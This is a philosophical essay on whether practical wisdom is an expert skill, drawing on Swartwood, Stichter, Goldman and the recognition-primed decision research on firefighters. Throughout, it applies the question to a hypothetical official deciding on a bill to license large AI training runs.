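# Practical wisdom as a form of expertise about whether AI goes well

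## Wisdom, expertise and the question of whether AI goes well

Practical wisdom (the Greek *phronesis*) is the ability to reliably make good decisions about what to do, all things considered. This means weighing every relevant fact and value, not only those that belong to one field or serve one given goal. Some philosophers hold that this ability is an expert skill. Jason Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, argues that it is the same kind of achievement as an experienced firefighter's decision-making skill. If so, some people might be expert at judging whether AI development is going well and what to do about it, and their expertise would differ from knowing a great deal about machine learning or arms control. Few authors have argued directly for or against that possibility. Most of the relevant arguments come from general work on wisdom and expertise, and whether they also hold for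 AI is a separate question.

### An official and her advisers

In a hypothetical case, a senior official with no technical training must decide whether to support a bill on the largest AI training runs, the computations in which a new model learns from data. The bill would bar companies from starting any run of that size for two years while a new regulator wrote licensing rules. After that, each one would need a licence.

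A machine-learning researcher can tell the official roughly how capable the models of the next two years would be and which safety methods would probably fail on them. An economist can estimate the losses from reduced investment and from getting useful products later. An arms-control specialist has a view on whether other governments would match the delay and whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. Even if all three are right about everything they tell her, she still does not know whether to support the bill. Somebody has to weigh a later cure for a disease against a somewhat smaller chance of a disaster, and expertise in these three fields does not determine how to do that. If the economist also tells her to oppose the bill, he is making that judgment himself and going beyond economics.

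Socrates met people in the economist's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) retells the episode from Plato's *Apology* in which he questions the politicians, poets and craftsmen of Athens. The craftsmen know the most, because they know their crafts, but they also claim to know things far outside them.

Members of the US Congress face choices much like the official's. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the bill closest to hers. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) describes the result as a permit system under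 a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose secretary could change the threshold for "advanced" as the technology changes.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that intervene at other points. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow a federal body to limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim thinks the SAFE AI Act is the strongest, but complains that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a very long wait at the present pace of AI. That complaint combines a prediction about AI with a view about which risks matter most.

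### Forecast, evaluation and decision

The question "Will AI go well?" involves three judgments. A forecast is a judgment about what will happen, for instance that AI systems will do most office work within ten years. An evaluation is a judgment about whether that would be good. A decision is a judgment about what to do now, such as whether to support an AI bill.

People who agree on a forecast can disagree about whether the outcome would be good. Two of the official's colleagues may both expect most office work to end. One welcomes this as a release from drudgery, while the other thinks it would take away much of what gives people a place in the world. More data about AI progress would not settle their disagreement, because they already expect the same thing.

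The reason goes back to David Hume, who observed that no description of how things are implies, on its own, how they ought to be. Swartwood and Tiberius, in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, illustrate the point with drunk driving. Driving drunk raises the risk of injury and death, but the conclusion that one ought not to do it requires a second premise, that one ought not to raise that risk. They use the argument to show that psychologists cannot find out what wisdom is by experiment alone, but it applies readily to the licensing delay. If the researcher establishes that the delay would halve the chance of a serious accident, nothing follows about the bill until someone adds how much delay and expense that reduction is worth. People rarely state the second premise about drunk driving because everyone accepts it, whereas much of the dispute facing the official is about the corresponding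 premise for the bill.

Part of the evaluation is deciding whose good counts. Stephen Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, quotes the naturalist Jane Goodall, who credits indigenous peoples with weighing how a major decision would affect people seven generations ahead. Grimm does not settle whether the wise person must look that far ahead, and the answer could change what the official does even if her forecast stays the same. A two-year wait for new medicines weighs heavily if she counts only people now alive, because some of them will die in those two years. If she also counts everyone who may live later, even a slight cut in the chance of a permanent catastrophe might outweigh the wait.

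A forecast and an evaluation are not enough to settle her decision either. She needs a forecast for each thing she could do, including options nobody has proposed, such as a one-year delay or an exemption for medical research. She must also decide how far to rely on forecasts she only half trusts, and when to stop asking for more. Facts matter at every step. Swartwood and Tiberius themselves say that acting well requires some accurate knowledge of how things are, and an official with admirable values but a hopelessly wrong idea of what AI can do would decide badly. Hume's point does not settle how much technical knowledge she would need, which is a hard question.

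### What practical wisdom is

Swartwood says the wise person asks how to live "period", rather than how to live given some particular goal. An economist can tell an official what to do if she wants growth, and an arms-control specialist can tell her what to do if she wants a treaty that other countries will keep. A practically wise person would have to be able to tell her what to do when she wants both and cannot fully have either.

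Practical wisdom also differs from deep understanding of how the world works, which philosophers call theoretical wisdom. Swartwood and Tiberius imagine a polymath scientist who understands the origin of the universe and the laws of physics, and can reliably predict how people will behave. Such a person might still be foolish or vicious, with little grasp of what matters in a human life. The example is relevant to AI because even the best forecaster of AI progress could be a poor guide to what to do about it.

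Aristotle drew the older distinction, between *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and *techne*, or craft skill. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a craft is a reasoned capacity to make something, and its end is the thing made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* gives his examples: shipbuilding aims at a ship, medicine at health and generalship at victory. Practical wisdom is a capacity to act, and good action is its own end. It also has a wider scope, since the practically wise person deliberates well about the good life in general, while the doctor deliberates about health. Aristotle adds that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who makes it unawares, but a person who acts badly on purpose is less wise than one who does so by accident. He concluded that practical wisdom is a virtue and not a craft, so anyone who now models it on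 skill has to explain why his reasons no longer hold. In his terms, training a large model is a craft because it makes a product, which engineers can test, while deciding whether anyone should train it belongs to practical wisdom.

Aristotle thought *phronesis* covered politics as well as running one's own life, so it can apply to something like a licensing regime. His example of a practically wise man is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Aristotle also held that political wisdom and practical wisdom are the same state of mind, though they differ in essence. Grimm similarly allows that if a wise person cares mainly about a community, knowing how to live well must mean knowing what it takes for the community to flourish.

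Grimm also divides this knowledge into three parts, which fit public decisions fairly well. A wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. Grimm illustrates a failure of the second part with Smith, a husband who rightly prizes a loving marriage but wrongly believes he has one, although his selfishness has been eroding it for years. A government could likewise prize safe AI but wrongly believe that its companies had already achieved it.

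The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a longer list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The wise person knows, among many other things, which means reach a goal without sacrificing too much, what dangers threaten it, what nobody can feasibly achieve, when to take a long-term view, and how hard institutions and human nature are to change. Almost every item is relevant to the official's bill. The list also makes it doubtful that one person could know all of this well about a technology that changes as fast as AI.

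### Two definitions of expertise

Whether such a person would be an expert depends on which of two competing definitions we use. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skills or methods to answer new questions with it. Having more true beliefs than most people is not enough, because if nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, a person who avoids a few of the common errors is still not an expert. Goldman therefore adds a threshold, which he admits is vague.

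Goldman also separates the main questions of a field from questions about the evidence and about what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows all the evidence and all the opinions but is largely wrong on the main questions is an expert only in a weak sense. Well-read people hold incompatible views about the dangers of AI, so on his definition they cannot all be experts in the strong sense, though they may all be experts in the weak one.

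The other definition is based on what a person does. Swartwood, who divides expert decision-making into five abilities, defines expert skill as skill that lets someone perform reliably well, and reliably better than non-experts. The standard in psychology is similar. K. Anders Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, reserves the term "expert performance" for superior results that a person can reproduce on tasks typical of the domain, as when chess masters almost always beat recreational players.

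The definitions overlap. Goldman's definition includes methods as well as beliefs, and he grants that no sharp boundary separates intellectual experts from people like violinists who excel at a skill. Jamie Carlin Watson, in *Expertise and Cognition*, reports Ericsson's view that even the knowledge truth-based accounts require comes only with training for performance. Still, learning does not guarantee good results. Ericsson notes that people whose peers regard them as experts are sometimes no better than novices at tasks central to their work, such as picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts.

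Goldman's definition of expertise fits the official's advisers well but fits the official less well, because she could learn everything they know and still choose badly. The definition also requires that there be truths for the expert to believe. Events will eventually show whether the forecast about AI was true, but the evaluation can be true only if there are facts about what is good. Someone who denies that there are such facts will say that there is nothing in evaluation to be expert in.

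The performance definition suits a claim about wisdom better, since wisdom is an ability to decide well, and it does not count reading alone as expertise. A sceptic can still ask by what standard a decision counts as good. The definition also sets a test that is very hard to run on judgments about AI. A chess player meets the same task thousands of times and learns who won, while the official may face one decision of this kind in her career and will never see what would have happened had she chosen otherwise.

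### Being an expert and being known as one

Whether all-things-considered judgment about AI could be an expertise is then a separate question from whether anyone could identify any people who have it.

The two questions are easy to confuse because in familiar trades their answers come together. Ericsson quotes Socrates on the Athenian assembly, which sent for builders when deciding about buildings and shipwrights when deciding about ships, and shouted down anyone else who tried to advise. The citizens assumed that these subjects could be taught, and they knew whom to call. The passage names no one to consult about whether the city should want more ships, which is the kind of question the official has.

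On both definitions, expertise is a fact about the person and not about her reputation. Goldman therefore distinguishes experts from reputational experts, who are widely believed to be experts. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, adopts Goldman's definition and points out that an astrophysicist with an excellent reputation, credentials and several positions might be an expert only in appearance. Someone with none of these might be a real expert, because favouritism and discrimination affect who gets the positions, and some able people never seek them.

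A civil servant might judge new technologies better than her colleagues for twenty years, in memos that nobody kept. She would have the skill, because she performs reliably well and reliably better than others, but no outsider could find that out. Wise judges of AI could likewise exist even if nobody can identify them, so an argument that they exist would not tell an official whom to consult.

Recognizing an expert is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, as Goldman recounts, Socrates asks whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. Doctors can at least be judged by whether their patients recover. Philosophers speak of a credentials problem for moral experts, because the people who most need such an expert seem least able to pick one out. Even if the official is a wise judge herself, her confidence would be poor evidence of it, since the craftsmen Socrates questioned were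 confident too.

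## Swartwood's argument that practical wisdom is an expert skill

Wise judges of AI can exist only if people can acquire practical wisdom. Swartwood compares wisdom with firefighting partly to show that they can. In brief, he argues that an expert understands how to conduct herself in some area, a wise person understands how to conduct herself all things considered, and so wisdom is an expert skill. He does not discuss AI, so applying his account to the official's bill goes beyond what he argues.

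Swartwood's account is meant to describe real-world wisdom, the approximation to perfect wisdom that at least some actual people could hope to reach. A perfectly wise person would always conduct herself as excellently as possible. Fire commanders make mistakes and are still experts, so an official could occasionally misjudge a bill and still have real-world wisdom.

### What a wise person understands

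Swartwood places decisions about how to live in a domain of complex choice, where many factors interact in complicated ways and the person deciding has limited time and mental capacity. They also belong to a domain of challenging performance, where carrying out a decision requires people to keep their behaviour, feelings and motivation coordinated, which they learn to do only with practice. Chess is complex but not challenging in this sense, because a player who has found a good move has no trouble making it. Giving up smoking is a relatively simple choice that is hard to carry out. The official's decision is both complex and challenging. What would be lost in a two-year delay depends on what the next models could do, which depends partly on whether other countries go on training them. If she decides to support the bill, she may then have to maintain an unpopular position through months of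 lobbying.

Understanding how to conduct oneself in a domain means being able to identify the reasons that bear on acting well there, accurately, in a wide range of situations, and not by luck. Some of these are success reasons, which favour an action because it would achieve the domain's goals or help to. Others are self-regulative reasons, which favour a step because it would overcome an obstacle in oneself. Swartwood gives the example of a dog trainer who sees that a dog that avoids people's eyes needs a treat whenever it looks at her (a success reason). She also sees when her own fear or tiredness is about to spoil a session with a difficult animal, and what to do about it (a self-regulative reason). Similarly, the official has a success reason to support the bill if other governments would probably match the delay, and a self-regulative reason to put off her answer until Monday if a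 lobbyist has just spent an hour flattering her.

A person can have good values and still lack this understanding. In another of his examples, Tamika finds out that a friend has lied to her. She cares about honesty and about the friendship, but many people who care about both would handle the situation badly. Because she is wise, she can tell that honest communication matters most here and that she should confront her friend gently and directly.

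Whether wisdom includes a grasp of self-regulative reasons depends on whether we mean perfect wisdom or the wisdom real people can have. Following the philosopher John McDowell, Swartwood holds that a perfectly virtuous person is never tempted to act wrongly. Someone who wants to tell a racist joke at a party but holds it back has a worse character than someone who finds the joke unappealing. A perfectly wise person would therefore have no inner obstacles to manage, but real people have many, so their wisdom has to include ways of overcoming them.

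### How a fire commander decides

Swartwood bases his picture of experts mainly on the recognition-primed decision model, which psychologists first developed by talking to firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about hard or unusual incidents. They identified 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognized the situation as a familiar type and responded in the usual way for that type. Officers weighed options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent of cases. The researchers had expected officers under time pressure to compare just two options, and had thought even that a radical hypothesis.

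In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) describes a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. The man had taken his hose into a burning house, and Klein asked why he had not sprayed it from outside. The firefighter said that this would obviously have driven the fire deeper into the building. He had noticed the structure of the house and its distance from its neighbours, but no alternative had occurred to him.

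According to the model, a commander first recognizes a pattern. From it she knows what to expect, which cues to watch and which goals are realistic, and a typical action comes to mind. If she has any doubt about the action, she tests it by imagining how it would go. If it seems to work, she orders it. If it has a flaw, she tries to fix it, and if she cannot, she considers the next option that comes to mind. She chooses the first option that will do, without looking for the best one.

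A rescue at a highway overpass shows the process step by step, although it took less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew. He judged that fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device had the same drawback. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to their ladders and which buckles easily from behind, and he sent for one. It was a reasonable choice but not a very good one. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

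Experts also notice when a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern. A fire officer inside a house sprayed what looked like the seat of a fire, but the water had little effect, and the rooms grew very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he reacted to the mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition. They cite an estimate that a chess master can recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns at sight.

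Experts have to deliberate when a situation matches nothing they remember. Klein and colleagues describe a fire at an oil pumping station, where a ruptured tank sent up flames over 50 feet high. The site had no water, and the fire companies, which came from six small towns, had never dealt with anything like it. The chiefs argued for two days over what to try and spent the third day only planning. They contained the fire after about a week, largely because they called in consultants who had fought such fires before and knew at once what to do. An official deciding on the first bill of its kind is probably more like these chiefs than like a commander at a house fire, and there may be no consultants with relevant experience to call in.

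The fire study supports less than people sometimes conclude from it. Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided, not whether they decided well. They interviewed no novices for comparison, relied on the officers' memories, and offered the model as a hypothesis. Other research gives it better support. Adriaan de Groot found that chess grandmasters quickly spotted the most promising moves, which mediocre players often did not consider, and Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have replicated the model in military command, system design and the running of offshore oil installations. They also acknowledge that researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. That works well enough in firefighting, where colleagues can see how well someone controls fires. It would work much less well for judgments about AI, where a high reputation might reflect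 little more than agreement with one's peers.

### The five abilities

Swartwood takes three abilities from the recognition-primed model and adds two from broader research on expertise.

Intuitive ability lets an expert see what to do quickly and without conscious reasoning. A father hears his daughter say that school was "fine" and knows to leave the subject alone until supper. When a company executive promises that the industry will police itself, the official might immediately recognize a promise she has heard from other industries and ask who will check.

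When no answer comes to mind, or only a doubtful one does, the expert needs deliberative ability, which is the ability to search for options and test them slowly and with effort. A couple deciding whether to take in an elderly parent will consider whether they can afford it, whether the parent can manage the stairs and what the parent wants. The official could work out what would follow from the full two-year delay, a shorter one or no bill, and then check which of these results depend on a forecast she does not trust.

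Metacognitive ability is the ability to tell when to rely on intuition and when to deliberate. A manager who instantly dislikes a job applicant can ask whether she has noticed something relevant about him or merely dislikes his accent. If the official immediately feels that the bill is reckless, she can ask where that feeling comes from. It deserves some weight if it comes from twenty years of watching technology bills go wrong, but none if it comes from a film she saw last month. Even with that experience, she would still have to ask how closely this bill resembles the earlier ones.

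Experts in challenging domains also need self-regulative ability, because someone can know what to do and still fail to do it. With this ability, they can work out how to manage their surroundings, feelings and motives so that they carry out what they have decided. For example, someone might write an angry email and leave it unsent until morning. An official who knows that she tends to agree with whoever spoke to her last could ask for all submissions on the bill in writing. The evidence for this ability comes from studies of volleyball players, musicians and writers. Swartwood admits that this research is fairly new, and extending it to every domain of challenging performance is his own inference.

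Self-cultivating ability lets people arrange their practice and experience so that their other abilities improve over the years. Someone who keeps upsetting his colleagues might ask a blunt friend what he is doing wrong and then try something different. The official could write down what she expects from each technology bill she votes on and check her predictions two years later. Swartwood includes this ability because even experts do not always make the best decision and can still improve, and because they could hardly have become experts without it.

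### Three premises and two conclusions

The full argument has three premises:

1. Where choices are complex and hard to carry out, real people who understand how to conduct themselves very probably do so by means of the five abilities.
2. Wisdom is an understanding of how to conduct oneself in a domain of that kind.
3. Expert decision-making skill is simply the possession of the five abilities in some domain.

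Swartwood concludes from premises 1 and 2 that wisdom in real people very probably consists of the five abilities. He then adds premise 3 and concludes that wisdom is an expert decision-making skill.

Premise 2 rests on philosophical argument, and the other two on psychology. For premise 1, Swartwood points out that the same abilities turn up in every domain of complex choice that researchers have studied. He explains that when many factors interact, a person needs a fast way to see what to do. Because fast judgment makes errors, she also needs slow judgment to correct it and a way of deciding which to use. Given how human minds work, he thinks it "really, really likely" that understanding will take this form.

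Swartwood states the second conclusion more firmly than his premises justify. It depends on the first, which is only very probable, so it cannot be more certain than that. It also fits real-world wisdom better than perfect wisdom. A perfectly wise person would have no inner obstacles and no use for self-regulative ability, so by premise 3 she would lack expert skill. Swartwood says we can also learn about perfect wisdom from the argument, but this seems true only in the looser sense that both kinds are an understanding of how to conduct oneself.

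A bigger limitation is that premise 1 is conditional, because it describes what understanding would consist of in anyone who had it and leaves open whether anyone does. One could argue in the same way that a real expert at picking shares would have the five abilities, even if no such expert exists. Swartwood holds that people develop wisdom as they develop other skills, through practice with feedback, so his optimism depends on whether people get such feedback on all-things-considered decisions. He counts historical forecasting among the areas where intuition does not become reliable.

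### From fires to the rest of life

Even if people can be expert in firefighting and chess, it does not follow that anyone can be expert in life as a whole. Experts are often good at only part of their own job. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they believe it is the rule among professionals. If someone can be skilled at only part of auditing, it would be surprising if one skill covered friendship, money and legislation. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Stichter reports a related worry from the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, that the comparison with skill became plausible through discussion of single virtues such as courage and kindness, while living well as a whole is a much bigger thing to be skilled at.

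Perhaps, then, people can be wise in some areas and not in others. That might be enough for the official, who doesn't need her adviser to be wise about marriage too. But all-things-considered judgment is harder to confine to one area than auditing is. Whoever advises her on the bill has to weigh medical progress, jobs, relations with other countries and the interests of people not yet born, and someone who is good at one of these comparisons may not be good at the next.

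Time pressure is another reason for caution. Klein and colleagues studied fire commanders because they have to decide quickly, and Swartwood's case for intuition also relies on the fact that people with limited time cannot reason everything out. The official has months and a staff. Klein argues that formal methods do poorly even when there is time, and reports that people told to list and score their options made worse decisions than when they drew on their own experience. But this supports trusting experience only where people have some, and nobody has much experience with bills like hers.

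Swartwood allows that the balance among the abilities can differ between domains. Premise 1 could therefore hold for the official even if she does most of her work by deliberating and uses intuition mainly to sense which questions to ask. In that case, however, the studies of firefighters are weak evidence about how well anyone could do her job, because they show what people can achieve through fast recognition after hundreds of similar cases.

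### Whether shared abilities make wisdom a skill

Swartwood claims that wisdom is the same type of achievement as a commander's expertise, not the very same achievement. Even if both consist of the same five abilities, they can differ as typing and piano playing do, which both take quick fingers, a sense of rhythm and long practice. Typing and piano playing are still both skills, and Swartwood's argument needs only that much similarity. A critic must therefore show that a real difference between wisdom and a commander's expertise changes either the type of achievement or the list of abilities.

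This defence works partly because the five abilities are so general. Doing almost anything difficult well involves seeing what to do, thinking it over, knowing when to think, managing oneself and learning from practice. Finding these abilities in both a fire commander and a wise person is therefore less striking than finding a specific similarity, such as the same way of weighing risks. The comparison still rules out the idea that wisdom is a special faculty unlike anything else people learn, but it does not show that the methods that train good commanders would train good judges of AI policy.

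Stichter is generally sympathetic to the idea that virtues are skills, but he doubts that Swartwood has captured what is central to practical wisdom. He thinks the five abilities describe expertise in general and leave out the wise person's broad knowledge of what is good and bad for people. This objection is about choosing ends, and Swartwood partly anticipated it in his original article, where he points out that firefighters also have to choose between competing goals.

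Another objection, about motivation, comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who argues that a person can have a skill and fail to use it, whereas someone who fails to act wisely is to that extent not wise. Another philosopher, Gary Watson, argues that playing a tennis match half-heartedly doesn't count against a player's skill, but being kind half-heartedly does count against a person's kindness. Swartwood has three possible answers. Wisdom might be a skill together with the motivation to use it, or it might be an unusual skill that motivates its owner by itself. He prefers the third answer, that expertise already involves trained motives. For example, a commander decides well partly because experience has shaped what she fears and cares about. Stichter adds that nobody becomes an expert without years of commitment, and that people do call a surgeon who operates half-heartedly a bad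 doctor.

These replies narrow the gap but don't quite close it, because a bored surgeon might keep her skill for years. The first reply is probably the simplest, although it concedes that wisdom is more than a skill. That concession does little to rule out expertise about AI, because people could still learn the skilled part. But the official should ask both whether an adviser can judge well and whether he cares enough to do so when his employer would prefer a different answer.

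### Whether experts can give their reasons

Philosophers who compare virtue with skill disagree about how much a wise person reasons. In *Cultivating Practical Wisdom*, Swartwood (2013) illustrates the extremes with Levin from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and Plato's Socrates. Levin despairs whenever he asks himself what he is living for, but lives firmly and well once he stops asking. Socrates follows only the argument that seems best to him on reflection, and worries that without a definition of virtue he is bound to act badly.

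The philosopher Julia Annas sides with Socrates. *Ethical Expertise* (Stichter, 2007) describes her view that an expert in a genuine skill must be able to teach it, have a unified grasp of the principles of the whole field, and be able to explain and justify what she does by those principles. A mechanic who could repair only Toyotas would not be an expert by this standard. Annas admits that many actual skills fall short of it, but says this does not matter as long as some skills meet it, because virtue resembles those skills.

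Stichter objects that her only clear example is medicine, which even the ancient Greeks disagreed about. Some of them held that doctors learn by trial and error and not from deep theory, and he thinks modern research supports this view. One of his examples is a psychiatric nurse with more than 15 years' experience, whose colleagues respected her judgment. She could tell when a patient was psychotic but did not always know how to justify it to a doctor. Likewise, a chess master may be able to say only that he saw a move was right. On this early view of Stichter's, virtue is a sensitivity to particular situations that nobody can turn into general rules.

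Swartwood partly agrees with both Stichter and Annas. He accepts Stichter's view that experts act on recognition much of the time, with no principle in mind. But he argues that they also deliberate, both to check their intuitions and to deal with new situations, and that this requires something general to reason with. People form rough principles about what is kind or just by looking back over their decisions and asking whether these fit together into a life well lived. The principles help in hard cases, though people can seldom deduce the answer from them alone. Swartwood also criticizes Stichter's evidence, much of which comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who based their account on skills like driving rather than on research into complex decisions. Stichter has since adopted a similar position to Swartwood's. In his later chapter, he grants that expertise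 has both intuitive and deliberative sides, and says that Dreyfus seems to underestimate deliberation while Annas seems to overstate it.

This settles the psychological part of the dispute reasonably well, but it does not fully settle whether a wise person must be able to state her reasons. The five abilities do not include explaining one's reasons, and Swartwood says only that experts can probably put theirs into words to some extent. Experts sometimes need help to do this. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified a set of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings,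 and the researchers turned them into a training course.

Those nurses deserved trust before anyone had drawn out their reasons, because blood tests later showed whether they were right. Similarly, Stichter says, a chess master doesn't have to explain his moves as long as he keeps winning. He thinks morality is different, because it has no such simple test of success, people disagree about who the experts are, and laws and policies need explicit rules. These reasons all apply to the official. If she tells her colleagues only that she could see the bill was right, they have nothing to check, even if she is wise. But demanding reasons can also lead people to overlook experts. Stichter's later chapter reports that doctors took some expert nurses less seriously because they mistook the nurses' trouble in explaining themselves for a lack of knowledge. A government that listened only to advisers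 who could argue well would probably make the same mistake about some good judges of AI.

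## Whether a skill can include the choice of ends

The rules of chess settle what counts as winning, and a player can be superb without any view on whether chess is worth a lifetime's effort. A wise person, by contrast, has to judge which final ends (things people pursue for their own sake) are worth having. If no skill includes that task, wisdom is not a skill. Nobody could then be an expert on what the official's goals should be, though an expert might advise her very well on how to reach them.

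### The fixed-ends objection

Swartwood, in *Practice for Wisdom*, replies to this objection and attributes versions of it to the philosophers John Hacker-Wright, Kristján Kristjánsson and Matt Stichter. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A wise person must judge which final ends are worth pursuing.
2. No skill can require anyone to judge which final ends are worth pursuing.
3. Wisdom is therefore not a skill.

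The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the skill model has to reject one of them. The first is hard to reject. Kristjánsson and colleagues, whom Swartwood quotes, think a wise person weighs competing values by asking what promotes living well in general. A person could hardly do that without some view of what living well is.

Hacker-Wright (2023), in *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, supports the first premise with an example from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum. Someone swims through shark-infested water to get a floating five-dollar bill. If he cares more about staying alive, he is irrational by his own standards. But if he has a fetish for five-dollar bills, he is pursuing what he wants efficiently, and his mistake is about what is worth wanting. Two other people stay ashore, one because she simply prefers not to risk her life for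 five dollars and the other because she understands that a life is worth more than that. They behave identically, but Hacker-Wright holds that they use different capacities and that only the second shows wisdom. Two officials could likewise both vote for the licensing bill, one because she happens to dislike risk and the other because she has thought about how much a later cure matters compared with a small chance of disaster.

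People don't have to be philosophers to think about ends. Hacker-Wright's example is Augustine, who was walking through Milan, anxious about a speech in which he would have to praise the emperor with lies. He saw a drunken beggar enjoying himself and decided that the beggar was happier than he was. Augustine was comparing two ways of living, and he could do that without a complete ranking of everything good. So the first premise doesn't require the official to have a full theory of what AI is for.

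The case for the second premise comes mainly from Stichter (2015). In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, he imagines an expert tennis player who comes across a car accident on her way to a match and stops to help, knowing she will miss the match. She has judged correctly that saving lives matters more than tennis, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. He also points out that someone could become an expert torturer, fully committed to torturing well. Becoming wise would not make him better at it, because he would realize that he ought not to torture at all.

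These examples show that some skills do not include judging ends, but the second premise says that no skill can. Stichter thinks that virtues such as kindness and courage are skills even though they, unlike chess, require wisdom. He explains this difference by saying that not every skill deals with morality. A defender of Swartwood could similarly argue that wisdom is a skill that, unusually, includes judging ends.

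### Specifying an end and choosing one

Swartwood argues that firefighters also choose between competing goals. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter replies that firefighting merely has several fixed goals instead of one. The commander ranks these goals for each fire, but she does not ask whether lives or buildings are worth saving.

Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, thinks that even a single fixed end can leave an expert with a great deal to work out about what to do. The end of medicine is always health. But when a patient with incurable suffering competently asks to come off life support, her doctor has to decide whether agreeing is what pursuing health amounts to in her case.

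In the conference draft *Critical Reflection on a Flourishing Life*, Stichter (2020) accepts that skilled people often have to make an end more specific to fit the case at hand. He distinguishes this from deciding which ends make up a good life, which he regards as the special work of wisdom.

The distinction is clear in chess but much less clear where the end is vague. Suppose the official has already accepted "safe AI" as her end. She still has to decide whether an AI system is safe if it never causes an accident but leaves most people dependent on two companies. Her answer formally only specifies an end she already had, but it may matter more than her decision to want safe AI. "Living well" is vaguer still, and Stichter counts working out what it consists in as part of choosing ends. He and Birondo therefore disagree more about whether doctors ever do something similar than about what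 wise people do.

### Setting goals and striving for them

Stichter bases his account on self-regulation theory, the psychological theory of how people adopt and pursue goals. In this theory, a goal is a state of affairs that someone values and works to bring about. Setting a goal means deciding whether to commit to it, based on how desirable and feasible it seems. Striving begins once the person has committed and has to work out how to succeed.

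Goals also form hierarchies. Someone who wants to become a philosopher needs a more concrete goal to act on, such as applying to graduate school. The lower goal is often a means to the higher one, but sometimes it is part of the higher one. Stichter thinks that being honest, for example, is part of what it is to live well.

One version of the theory, the Rubicon model, divides action into four phases: choosing a goal, planning how to reach it, acting, and evaluating the result. Choosing and evaluating belong to goal setting, because evaluation covers whether the goal was worth having as well as whether the plan worked. Planning and acting belong to goal striving. Stichter places the fire commander's choice between goals in the action phase. She may wonder whether she wants to be a firefighter after a bad day, but not while fighting the fire.

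Stichter holds that wisdom belongs to the two goal-setting phases. He applies this view to Grimm's three kinds of knowledge: of what is good, of where one stands in relation to it, and of how to get it. He points out that even a thermostat has a goal, a way of checking whether the room has reached it, and a way of getting closer. Nobody thinks thermostats are wise, so he concludes that these three functions do not show what wisdom in particular contributes. He reserves the word "wisdom" for knowing what is good, and treats knowing how to achieve it as a matter of skill in virtues such as kindness and justice.

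On this account the official needs wisdom before the vote, to decide what the bill is for, and again when the two years are over, to ask whether fewer accidents were worth the wait. In between, she mostly needs other abilities. The division works less well for a decision that has no precedent. If a colleague proposes an exemption for medical research on the morning of the vote, and the official has never compared medical progress with the risk of disaster, she must form her priorities on the spot. Stichter allows for some of this. He says that people can move between the phases in a different order, and that striving for an imprecise goal sometimes makes it clearer.

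### Whether wisdom is one skill or several

Stichter has changed his mind about what kind of thing wisdom is, though not about what it does. In the 2015 article he argued that virtues are the moral subset of skills and that, unlike other skills, they require wisdom about how different activities fit into a good life. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* he argued that wisdom is not a single skill. He described it as knowledge about what is valuable, gained through experience, and said that such knowledge does not seem to fit the model of a skill. By the 2020 draft he had left open whether wisdom is a skill, and suspected that it might need at least two distinct skills.

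His reason is that people reflect on their ends in two ways. Everyone grows up with some idea of a good life from parents, religion, friends and the wider culture. A person can ask whether her career and habits fit that idea, or whether the idea itself is right. Someone might do the first very well and never attempt the second, and Stichter warns that a person can be exemplary by the standards of a corrupt morality, like someone who tries to be the best Nazi he can be. Questioning an inherited idea may also take imagination and the ability to see things from other people's perspectives, which are perhaps further skills.

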